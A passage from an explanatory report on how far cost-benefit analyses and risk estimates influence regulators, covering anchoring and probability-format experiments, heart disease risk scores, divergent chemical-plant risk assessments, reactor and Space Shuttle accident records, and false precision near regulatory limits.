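Many analyses gave officials no net-benefit figure to follow. Hahn and a colleague, Patrick Dudley, checked 74 analyses of environmental regulations from three administrations and found that 69 per cent did not quantify net benefits, the benefits minus the costs.

Some of the gaps were hard to avoid, since nobody may know how much illness a pollutant causes, but others were easy to avoid. Among 60 analyses that put a money value on some costs and considered at least one alternative, 11 did not estimate the cost of any alternative, even though the analysts had already built the cost models they needed. Two other analyses, on protecting farm workers from pesticides and on waste from wood preservatives, estimated the number of lives saved but did not multiply it by the value of a statistical life. European assessments were no better on this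 point. Of 70 that the European Commission completed by June 2005, only 13 per cent gave a best estimate of net benefits.

The quality of the American analyses did not clearly improve over time, although the White House knew about the problem. *Identifying the Analytical Implications of Alternative Regulatory Philosophies* compares the 15 reports on regulation that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations issued between 1997 and 2012. Nearly all of the reports called for better analyses.

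The law can also prevent regulators from following a cost-benefit analysis. When Van Houtven and Cropper wrote, only two environmental statutes, the ones covering pesticides and toxic substances, required the EPA to balance costs and benefits. The agency could not consider cost at all when setting national air quality standards. When limiting what factories discharge into water, it had to consider costs but not benefits. Even if an analysis showed that such a standard's costs exceeded its benefits, officials had no legal power to relax it for that reason.

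The president's order was never a strict decision rule. Under Reagan's version, an agency was not supposed to adopt a regulation unless its benefits exceeded its costs. In 1993 President Clinton softened this, requiring agencies to decide only that the benefits "justify" the costs and letting them consider benefits that nobody has put a dollar value on. An official can therefore approve a rule whose estimated costs exceed its estimated benefits, as the NRC's commissioners did when they ordered stronger vents, and still comply with the order.

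White House reviewers also work for a president who has views of his own. In *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis* (2006), Stuart Shapiro, a former reviewer, separates cases in which the analysis and the White House agree from those in which they conflict, since only the conflicts show which one prevails. He concludes that the White House usually does. During Clinton's eight years, reviewers returned only 16 rules to agencies for reconsideration. Under President George H. W. Bush, they returned 28, 21 and 29 in his first three years but only nine in the fourth, when he was running for re-election. Shapiro could find no homeland security rule that the George W. Bush administration had rejected, although several had very high costs and vague benefits.

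These counts are weak evidence on their own, because agencies may have stopped submitting rules that they expected reviewers to return. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent effect could be very important. The drop in an election year is harder to explain by deterrence, unless agencies happened to submit better rules then.

Shapiro also explains why the opposite conflict, in which an analysis favours a regulation that the White House dislikes, is rarely visible. If the White House blocks the regulation, nothing is published. If the regulation goes ahead, the administration usually claims to have supported it from the start.

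### The rules that analysis did change

Leaded petrol is the well-documented exception. The Reagan administration had planned to abolish the limit on lead but tightened it instead. Hahn and Tetlock, drawing on an account by Albert Nichols, report that a preliminary analysis showed benefits so far above the costs that the EPA quickly organised a more detailed one. The second analysis supported a tighter standard than the agency had proposed, with net benefits of between $4 billion and $20 billion over four years, in 1983 dollars.

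That range is probably so wide mainly because of the $18 billion benefit from lower blood pressure. Without it, the net benefit falls to roughly the lower end. Most of the remaining benefit comes from cheaper car maintenance, worth about $3 billion, and from savings of almost $2 billion on medical treatment and remedial education for children with dangerous levels of lead in their blood. Another $600 million comes from preventing drivers from putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, which ruins the catalysts that clean the exhaust. Few analyses would still show a net benefit without their largest item. The asbestos-cement pipe ban, at $45 million per case, would have looked sensible or absurd depending on the value officials placed on a life.

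Analysis more often changed the details, such as how strict a rule should be, as the economists in Morgenstern's twelve cases had found. Robert Hahn saw something similar while working on the White House version of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Early drafts would have required controls on toxic emissions that were either impossible or extremely expensive for what they achieved. The final law was less strict, partly because of the economic analysis, although Hahn says politics also mattered.

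Several of Williams's interviewees explained why large changes were rare. Staff tended to reuse approaches that had already survived a legal challenge, and one economist said colleagues quickly rejected new ideas. An earlier study of regulatory analysis described a "conveyer belt mind-set", in which the office in charge of a rule settled on one option early and kept to it. An economist who arrives after that can still argue about how strict the rule should be or when it should take effect.

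Changes like these can justify the expense of analysis even if it rarely determines a decision. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that a typical analysis of a major rule costs about $700,000, plus $20,000 to review. With about 100 major rules a year, the total is roughly $72 million. The estimated $200 million saved by letting refiners bank their early reductions in lead would have paid for more than two years of this work. Such savings are a good reason to do the analysis, but they are not evidence that officials generally follow it.

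### Cleaning up hazardous waste

Decisions about hazardous waste are a useful test because officials had detailed risk estimates for almost every site. Under the Superfund programme, the EPA decides how thoroughly to clean up the most contaminated land in the United States. The economists James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi assembled a database of the risks and costs at 150 sites where the agency had chosen a remedy in 1991 or 1992, according to *The Superfund Debate*, a review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

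*How Costly Is "Clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) finds that at most of the Superfund sites, cleanup would avoid fewer than 0.1 expected cancer cases, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. That cost is at least twice the limit implied by the asbestos bans. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* counts 101 such sites among the 145 where cleanup would avoid any cancer.

The EPA did consider risk, but it focused on the danger to an individual exposed to the waste rather than the number of people likely to become ill. A review published by the Independent Institute gives an example of two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. Site A has 1,000 residents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of cancer, so about one case is expected. Site B has 40,000 residents, each with a one-in-10,000 chance, so about four cases are expected. The cleanup would cost $200 million per expected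 case at A and $50 million at B, but a rule based on individual risk would put A first.

Britain limits individual risk to protect people in unusual danger, and the case for doing so is good. The case is weaker for Superfund, because only 14 of the 150 sites had anyone living on them. The risk at the others was often to somebody who might move there one day. Congress also limited the EPA's choices in 1986 when, worried that the Reagan administration was favouring polluters, it directed the agency to prefer permanent cleanups to containing the waste.

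Cost still had some effect on the choice of remedy. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied decisions at more than 100 sites and found that officials preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil, but not at any price. At larger sites, officials seemed willing to pay up to about $40 million extra to burn the soil instead of isolating it. The researchers found little evidence that the income or race of nearby residents affected that trade-off.

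Politics mattered more when officials decided how much risk to leave behind. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) found that the target level of risk at 130 sites depended largely on political variables and on common errors in judging risk, including anchoring. Officials treated risks to people who lived near a site the same as risks to imagined future residents. Political factors also affected how much the agency spent per cancer case avoided, especially at the least efficient cleanups. Hamilton and Viscusi argue in their book that, as a result, some sites that seriously endangered many people received too little attention.

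The estimates at these sites therefore did influence decisions, but through a rule that gave little weight to how many people would benefit and left officials room to respond to political pressure. Better estimates would not have changed either feature of the rule.

### Scoring agencies on how they used their analyses

For *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, Ellig and McLaughlin (2010) led a team at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, that tried to measure directly how much agencies used their analyses. The team read the analyses and published explanations for 45 major rules proposed in 2008 and scored each rule from 0 to 5 on 12 questions. One question was whether the agency gave evidence of using its analysis. Another was whether it had chosen the option with the highest net benefits or explained why not. An agency could score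 well on that question after choosing a different option, as long as it had clearly considered the figures.

About 20 per cent of the rules contained evidence that analysis had influenced a significant decision. More than 40 per cent contained no evidence that the agency had used it. In the rest, the analysis seemed to have had a marginal effect, consistent with what Morgenstern's economists reported.

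These proportions could be wrong in either direction. If an economist persuaded an official to drop an option before the agency published anything, the researchers would not have seen it. If an agency made its decision first and cited the analysis afterwards, they would have counted that as use. The researchers acknowledged both problems. The sample also included rules that set out how the government would spend money on programmes Congress had already designed. Their overall scores averaged 17 points out of 60, compared with 32 for the other rules, so they probably made agencies as a whole look less interested in analysis than the safety and environmental regulators were.

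Ellig and McLaughlin gave the EPA's analysis of a new air quality standard for lead 42 points out of 60, the second-highest total of the year. But the law did not allow the agency to consider the cost of complying when it set the standard. The analysis received two points out of five for use in the decision, because officials had relied on the part that dealt with health.

Rules with better analyses tended to show more evidence that the agency had used the analysis. Better analysis may make agencies more likely to use it, but officials who intend to use an analysis may also commission a better one, and some laws give agencies more reason than others to do the work properly. Ellig and McLaughlin did not claim to know which explanation was right.

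A second study makes the optimistic explanation less likely. Shapiro and Morrall examined ten years of data on 109 rules and found no relationship between the amount of information in an agency's analysis and the net benefits of the rule (summarised in *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis*, The Regulatory Review, 2012). Both supported cost-benefit analysis and had worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, and they said they were disappointed by the result.

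Net benefits varied more with political attention. Of 25 rules that drew relatively few public comments and came out before the last six months of an administration, 17 had net benefits above the median. Of 44 rules that drew many comments or came out in those final months, 30 were below it. Shapiro and Morrall interpret this as politics pushing agencies away from efficient choices. The cause could also run the other way, since a rule with high costs and modest benefits is likely to attract complaints. In either case, extensive analysis did not keep controversial rules from having low net benefits.

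Both parties have kept the requirement for cost-benefit analysis despite controversy over regulation. Gould (2023), a law scholar who advised the White House review office in 2021 and 2022, argues that Democratic and Republican administrations both have reasons to keep it, so they fight over how agencies apply it. An administration can change the result of an analysis by changing what it covers, as the EPA did in 2026 when it altered how it counts the health benefits of cleaner air.

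## How does seeing a number change the judgement of the person deciding?

Experiments give a more direct answer than government records, because researchers choose at random who sees a number. Psychologists' best-known finding on this topic is that even a number irrelevant to the question can shift people's judgement.

### Anchoring, from a wheel of fortune to the courtroom

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated it. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

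The two psychologists thought that people start from the number in front of them, adjust towards something plausible, and stop too soon. The numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so about 36 per cent of the difference carried through to the answers.

People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a test in which people had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512 among people who saw the numbers in that order and 2,250 among people who saw them in reverse. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. An engineer who guesses a combined probability could make the same mistake, but a PRA avoids it because analysts do the whole multiplication.

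Professionals are susceptible in their own fields too. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment on trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months for the same crime. The difference in sentences was again about 36 per cent of the difference between the anchors. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but the judges' experience clearly did not protect them from anchoring.

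In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three psychologists found that legal professionals' sentences still moved towards a prosecutor's demand when the number was random. They told some participants that it was random and had others produce it by throwing dice. Neither group had reason to assume, as a judge otherwise might, that the person playing the prosecutor had some grounds for the demand.

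Other researchers have found anchoring in estate agents' valuations of houses and in doctors' estimates of the chance that a patient has an illness. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that American judges awarded an injured person about 29 per cent less when the defendant had made the absurd claim that the case was worth under $75,000.

The basic anchoring effect has also been replicated. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments on 36 groups of participants, and anchoring was among the strongest results. Explanations of why it happens are less well supported, and psychologists have abandoned several of them. A Palo Alto University summary of research on legal decisions reports that anchoring is somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, and that an absurdly high demand still has an effect, but a smaller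 one than a merely high demand.

A risk estimate, unlike a wheel of fortune, is supposed to influence people. An official who changes her mind after reading a good estimate has learned something. Anchoring does harm when she knows the figure is unreliable but her judgement still ends up too close to it. The dice experiment suggests that warning her won't fully prevent this. The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the true value when it published its one-in-a-million accident figure, but the admission may have done little to weaken the figure's effect.

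### "Likely" or 65 per cent?

American intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers for probabilities. A 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If figures do give that impression, decision-makers who see them would be too willing to act on weak evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how seeing a number changes judgement on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and 1,458 members of the public recruited online. The first 208 officials, students at the National War College, read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each proposal had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Participants were randomly assigned to read the probabilities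 either as words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65 per cent. On seven-point scales, they rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information. The other 199 officials, at Air University, read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

| Participants | Proposal | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All | −0.10 (consistent with no effect) |
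| National War College | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 |
| Air University | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.81 |
| Online | All | −0.45 |
| Online | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.98 |

Seeing numbers made the online participants more cautious overall and did not make anyone reckless, but the evidence for officials is narrower. Of the nine versions that the War College students read, only the neutral hostage rescue gave a statistically significant result, and nine comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time. The result is credible mainly because it appeared again in the Air University group, where support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

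Friedman and colleagues did not establish why numbers made people cautious. The numbers may have made the odds easier to see. In the neutral version, there was a 65 per cent chance that the hostages were at the compound and an 80 per cent chance of rescuing them alive if they were. Multiplying the two gives a 52 per cent chance of success, which is lower than "likely" and "very likely" suggest.

The words and numbers may also have described different risks. The researchers translated "unlikely", the term for the chance of harming civilians, as 35 per cent, but earlier research that they cite found that people usually take it to mean about 16 per cent. Officials who read the word may therefore have thought the risk was less than half as high as the number indicated, although they also saw a scale showing where "unlikely" ranked among seven terms. If so, the experiment shows that numbers correct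 a misunderstanding, which is useful, but not that people treat the same risk differently once it has a number.

Agencies could also correct the misunderstanding by defining their words better. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied the official dictionaries that define terms such as "likely". It found that people better understood dictionaries based on evidence of how readers interpret the words than those used by the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence.

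### When people have to produce the number

Using numbers caused more problems when people had to estimate probabilities themselves. In a second experiment, the War College students and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half the participants gave percentages and the others chose from seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by its squared error, so lower scores were better. Giving a false statement a 90 per cent chance scored 0.81, and giving it 70 per cent scored 0.49.

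The officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used words. They gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points from an even chance, compared with 19 for words. The gap in scores depends partly on how one converts the words into numbers, and one reasonable method reduced it to 6 per cent. It was also concentrated among the weakest performers, and was not statistically significant among participants who scored better than the median.

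Training seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reported that two minutes of training significantly improved the performance of national security officials, in a study with 1,894 participants. A little practice is an easy precaution for an organisation that wants numerical estimates from its staff.

### Heart disease scores

Doctors have come closest to testing in real life whether a risk number changes decisions. They can combine a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking into a score, usually the chance of a first heart attack or stroke in the next five or ten years. Guidelines recommend that doctors use the score when deciding on treatment, which gives them something closer to a decision rule than most regulators have.

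*Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Karmali, Persell and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, covers 41 trials with 194,035 participants. The trials compared giving doctors or patients a risk score with usual care.

| Outcome | Usual care | With a score | Trials and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people given new or stronger cholesterol drugs | 10.7% | 15.7% | 11 trials, 14,175 people |
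| Higher-risk people given new or stronger blood pressure drugs | 11.4% | 17.2% | 8 trials, 13,255 people |
| Total cholesterol | 5.1 to 6.6 mmol/L | 0.10 mmol/L lower | 12 trials, 20,437 people |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 to 159 mmHg | 2.8 mmHg lower | 16 trials, 32,954 people |
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3 trials, 99,070 people |

The scores therefore seem to have changed doctors' prescribing by about half, patients' cholesterol and blood pressure by about 2 per cent, and the number of heart attacks and strokes hardly at all. Karmali and colleagues rated the evidence for all these results as low quality.

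The trials in the last row could easily have missed a small benefit from using the scores. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 higher-risk people would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and that each type of drug cuts that risk by a quarter. At the rates in the table, the score would put 50 more people on cholesterol drugs and 58 more on blood pressure drugs, which would prevent about three of the 100 events. That is within the trials' margin of error, which runs from a 5 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Two of the three trials were too small to measure the effect reliably, according to their own researchers, and the third covered only people with HIV in Switzerland.

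The trials also rarely tested a score on its own. Of the 41 trials, 31 included educational material for patients, 27 used tools to guide the decision, and 11 included counselling from a nurse. A doctor may have prescribed more because a computer prompted her, regardless of the score it displayed. Only three trials gave the comparison group the patients' individual measurements without the combined score, which would best separate the effect of the score from the effect of the measurements.

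Seeing a risk score sometimes led doctors to prescribe less. In a Spanish trial, a computer tool that calculated patients' risk reduced prescriptions of cholesterol drugs to low-risk patients but did not increase prescriptions to patients for whom the drugs were recommended. Treatment costs fell by 25 per cent, from €237 to €178 per patient. In an American trial, a handheld calculator also reduced inappropriate prescribing to low-risk patients but did not clearly increase appropriate treatment. American nuclear plant owners similarly used risk estimates when they asked to drop tests that contributed little to safety.

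A score has no effect if doctors ignore it. According to *Evaluating Cognitive Load in Clinical Workflows*, American primary care providers still fail to prescribe statins, the main cholesterol drugs, to about half of the patients who qualify under the guidelines. Few providers adopt the computer tools designed to help, which limits the tools' effect.

### One in 15 million, or 5 per cent?

The hostage experiment used everyday probabilities, such as an even chance. Safety regulators often deal with risks of one in a million, and people's answers about risks that small can depend heavily on how a researcher asks the question.

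The format people use to state a risk can change their estimate of it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked educated members of the public how likely humanity was to become extinct. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 per cent. When they answered in odds, as "one in" some number, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. These estimates imply very different priorities, because with eight billion people alive, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530.

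The two versions of the question also gave different examples of probabilities for comparison, and the version with odds included many very unlikely events. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the format alone would be enough to change people's answers, because they associate percentages with events like elections and odds with events like winning the lottery. Another expected the examples to matter more, since they could act as anchors. The survey changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two effects.

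The institute had also run a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the same risk. The median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, thought the wording would have affected both groups less than the public, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as one reader replied, an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still change the estimates enormously, and nobody had tested the effect on either group.

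The choice of unit can change people's judgements even of familiar quantities such as time. In one study that The Law Project describes, judges gave sentences about 43 per cent shorter when they set them in months instead of years, presumably because 24 sounds like more than two. A safety agency that asks experts for a very small probability should therefore ask in more than one format and check whether the answers agree.

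### From one person to an institution

Several parties may argue over an estimate at a regulator for months or years, unlike in most of these experiments, and they have reasons to attack each other's numbers. General Electric gave an extremely low estimate for the failure of reactor shutdown systems, but a consultant gave a much higher one, and General Electric's estimate did not prevent a stricter rule. A single extreme number probably has less influence when officials also have a rival estimate and a specialist who can explain what is wrong with the extreme one.

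A long debate doesn't guarantee that people will reconsider, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October and paid participants for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Some recalled that colleagues wrote hasty notes and took more than a week to respond. A regulator's debates may work better because it can compel a company to answer questions and explain its assumptions.

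A formal calculation can also free people from an anchor. Norman Rasmussen's team built its estimate from component failures and published it even though it was far above the figure that he and the Atomic Energy Commission had started with. Experts can still anchor when they guess the many inputs a calculation needs, and Viscusi and Hamilton found signs of anchoring in the government's targets for cleaning up hazardous waste.

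The overconfidence in the second security experiment may not carry over to professional analysts. Friedman and colleagues point out that other researchers checked a large number of real intelligence estimates and found the analysts underconfident overall. Survey respondents have little reason to hesitate before answering 95 per cent, unlike professionals, who have training, time and a reputation to protect.

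The willingness to wait for more information may help an officer considering a raid avoid a mistake, but it could have a quite different effect in an institution. When a regulator is considering a new safety requirement, waiting usually leaves the existing risk in place, and the company that would have to pay for the requirement has a strong reason to ask for another study. The dispute over shutdown systems, for example, lasted 15 years.

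## How accurate are risk estimates, and what harm does false precision do?

People tend to rely on a number once they have seen it, so it matters how accurate a typical risk estimate is. Nobody can look up the true frequency of a rare accident, so researchers have asked several teams to assess the same plant separately, and have compared estimates for a whole industry with its accident record. If teams disagree a hundredfold, most of them must be far from the truth, although agreement wouldn't prove them right.

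### Seven teams and one ammonia store

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results of ASSURANCE, a project the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries, including one from HSE, analysed the same store of ammonia, a poisonous gas used to make fertiliser. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams had the same documents, visited the site together once and asked the staff questions.

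All seven teams assessed the same eleven accidents. Six of them estimated a yearly frequency for each accident, and the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. In the first round, the highest and lowest frequencies for a single accident differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. The organisers then gave the teams common assumptions about pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked them to recalculate.

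| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Eight-inch supply pipeline leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

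In the second round, the teams' estimates were within a factor of 100 of each other for only seven of the eleven accidents, and the teams disagreed more about the truck's tank than they had before. Lauridsen and colleagues are therefore a little generous in summarising the round as a spread of one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception.

Much of the disagreement in the first round came from misunderstandings about the plant. For one pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. For another, one team thought ammonia flowed through it for 8,000 hours a year and another thought 20. A company's own engineers would probably not make these mistakes, so the first round exaggerates the error in ordinary assessments.

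The remaining differences are harder to remove. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or different figures from the same one, and disagreed about which causes to include. One team divided the failure of the truck's unloading arm into four causes, including a truck driving off by accident and a badly connected flange. It found data for only one cause and guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of the total. It estimated an annual chance of failure of about 2,100 in a million, while no other team's estimate was above six in a million. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the other teams may have been too optimistic if they left out driver error.

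The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. For a ruptured pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which ammonia could still kill one person in 100 ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ruptured tank on a ship, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, largely because nobody knew how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water, and the teams assumed anything from 8 to 60 per cent.

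Researchers can test predictions of how a gas cloud spreads against measured concentrations. HSE (2022) did this for at least 26 sets of computer predictions. In one family of models, some predictions agreed well with the data, but the outliers gave a spread of one to two orders of magnitude.

### What the spread meant for planners

Officials use estimates like these to decide how close to a chemical site people may build homes. Under the Dutch rules, a new plant must not expose its neighbours to a yearly risk of death above one in a million. Five teams gave directly comparable estimates of the average distance at which the risk fell to that level: 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres. A house 1,000 metres away would be far enough by two of these estimates and too close by the other three. A planner who had hired only one team would have had no sign that the answer depended on which team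 she hired.

In another test, the teams' estimates differed a hundredfold without changing the decision, because all of them put the store above the limit. The Dutch rules also limit accidents that kill many people at once, and at a frequency of one in 100,000 a year the limit was ten deaths. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. The researchers had invented a dense population around the plant, which made the limit easier to exceed.

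Analysts could warn planners about uncertainty by publishing a range with each estimate, but they tend to make the range too narrow. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of safety systems, the range each team gave for its own result was much narrower than the spread of results across teams.

### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

Nuclear power has the longest record to compare with its risk estimates. Recent assessments of 61 American reactors put core damage frequency between 4 and 100 per million reactor-years, with an average of about 50. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the total years of operation and got rates between 100 and 2,000 per million reactor-years. Critics concluded that the assessments were far too optimistic. Siu and colleagues, who were NRC staff, wrote their report partly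 in reply to this criticism.

The comparison depends on what counts as an accident. One list has six damaged reactors: Fermi 1 (an experimental reactor in Michigan), one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima failures, so they were not independent. The table shows how likely the accident record would be if the true rate everywhere were the American average of 50 in a million.

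| Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate, per million | Chance of at least this many at a true rate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six reactors, as if independent | 6 | 15,400 | 390 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 15,400 | 260 | 0.8% |
| The same, without Fermi 1 | 3 | 15,400 | 195 | 4% |
| American commercial reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 260 | 17% |

In the last row, the observed rate is five times the estimate, but one accident could easily be bad luck. Siu and colleagues calculate that the American record fits a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 800 in a million. That range includes the estimated average of 50 and a rate 16 times as high. A second accident would double the observed rate, and if Three Mile Island's operators had left the pumps running, the rate might have been zero.

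The estimates look worse against the worldwide rows, but those rows pool all reactors as if they were the same. Chernobyl's design and operating rules were very different from those of American plants, and American owners made many changes after Three Mile Island. Siu and colleagues are right that a worldwide average is a poor guide to one plant today. Accepting their objection also makes the estimates harder to test, because every improvement to a plant makes its past record less relevant.

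The next decade of reactor operation will not settle whether the estimates are accurate either. NRC staff put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 5 per cent over ten years. If the true risk were five times as high, the country would still have a 78 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

The record can still rule out very low figures. If the true worldwide rate had been one accident per million reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,400 reactor-years would have been less than one in a million. Some assessments of new reactor designs give accident frequencies near or well below one per million reactor-years. The accidents at older plants do not prove these estimates wrong, but the industry's history is a good reason to ask what the analysts have left out.

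### Checking the parts and missing the rest

Analysts can check the parts of a reactor assessment much better than the total. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and a pump at one plant is a fair guide to a similar pump at another. NRC studies found that the component failure rates in earlier assessments generally agreed with experience. Similar studies of whole safety systems found reasonable agreement for four of five types and had too little data on the fifth. In early assessments, experts overestimated how often accidents would begin.

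The large errors have more often come from what an assessment left out. Rasmussen's team gave fires only a cursory analysis, although a serious one broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Analysts concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study in 1990 showed that the risk during shutdown could be comparable. According to the US National Academies, Japanese assessments before the Fukushima accident covered only faults that began inside the plant. They therefore left out tsunamis, and anyone who took the result as the plant's total risk was treating the tsunami risk as zero.

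Careful work on the parts of a risk estimate can make it harder to notice what the estimate leaves out. A figure built from thousands of well-documented failure rates looks more reliable than a guess, and it may be more reliable for everything it includes.

### The Space Shuttle

Sometimes a few events are enough to decide between two estimates. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it at about one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

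The shuttle's record before Challenger was too short to show whether the risk of a loss was one in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, or one in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and the chance of that was 79 per cent even at the engineers' rate. A manager who took those flights as confirmation of the lower figure was mistaken, because they fitted the engineers' estimate almost as well.

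NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing at least two was 39 per cent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. The managers were therefore badly wrong, but the record can't confirm the engineers' exact figure, because it is also reasonably consistent with a true rate of one in 30 or one in 200.

### How a wider range can change the answer

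False precision does the most harm when an estimate is close to a limit. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly accident frequency of up to ten in a million, and analysts' median estimate is three in a million. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the analysts think the true frequency is as likely to be above three in a million as below it.

Analysts often describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The true frequency is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. Analysts can calculate the mean from the median and the 95th percentile, the value they are 95 per cent sure the true frequency does not exceed. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, for example, the mean is about 2.7 times the median.

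1. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so the standard deviation is 2.303 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40.
2. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(1.40² ÷ 2), which is about 2.66. That gives a mean of eight in a million.
3. The limit is 3.33 times the median, and the logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20. The limit is therefore 1.20 ÷ 1.40 = 0.86 standard deviations above the middle, and about 20 per cent of the curve is beyond that point.

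The next table repeats the calculation for a narrower and a wider range.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Median, per million | 95th percentile, per million | Mean, per million | Chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 8 | 20% |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 25 | 28% |

The median is the same in every row, and a regulator who compares it with the limit would approve all three plants. One who uses the mean, as the NRC does for licence changes, would approve only the first two. One who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit would approve only the first.

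Using the mean makes the decision depend on the width of the range, which analysts know less well than its middle. In this example, the mean reaches the limit when the 95th percentile is about 13 times the median. The plant would pass if an analyst put the 95th percentile at 36 in a million and fail if the analyst put it at 42. Analysts don't know enough about rare accidents to tell which of those estimates is more accurate.

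The ranges that analysts publish are also usually too narrow for this purpose. In most of the older American reactor assessments with full ranges, the 95th percentile was at least nearly ten times the 5th. A tenfold range puts the 95th percentile at about three times the median, as in the first row. But these ranges normally reflect only uncertainty about inputs such as failure rates, not about the model itself or the accidents it omits. Including those uncertainties could move a plant from the first row to the second or third.

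A single figure does not show these uncertainties. Lewis's reviewers criticised Rasmussen's team for understating its uncertainties, and at Davis-Besse the NRC's analysts calculated no range, so managers could not tell which row applied. At Watts Bar, the owner's revision reduced the estimate about fourfold, which moved the plant from above the NRC's benchmark to below it. That reduction is smaller than the width of a typical uncertainty range. Siu and colleagues advise readers to remember these uncertainties when they see results with several significant digits.

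A regulator can reduce the harm by treating results near a limit as undecided. HSE does something similar in its checklist, which instructs inspectors not to rely on a cost ratio within a factor of three of the cut-off. In the planning example, an official with all five distances could allow homes beyond 1,700 metres, refuse them within 800 metres, and ask for more work or apply another test for those in between.
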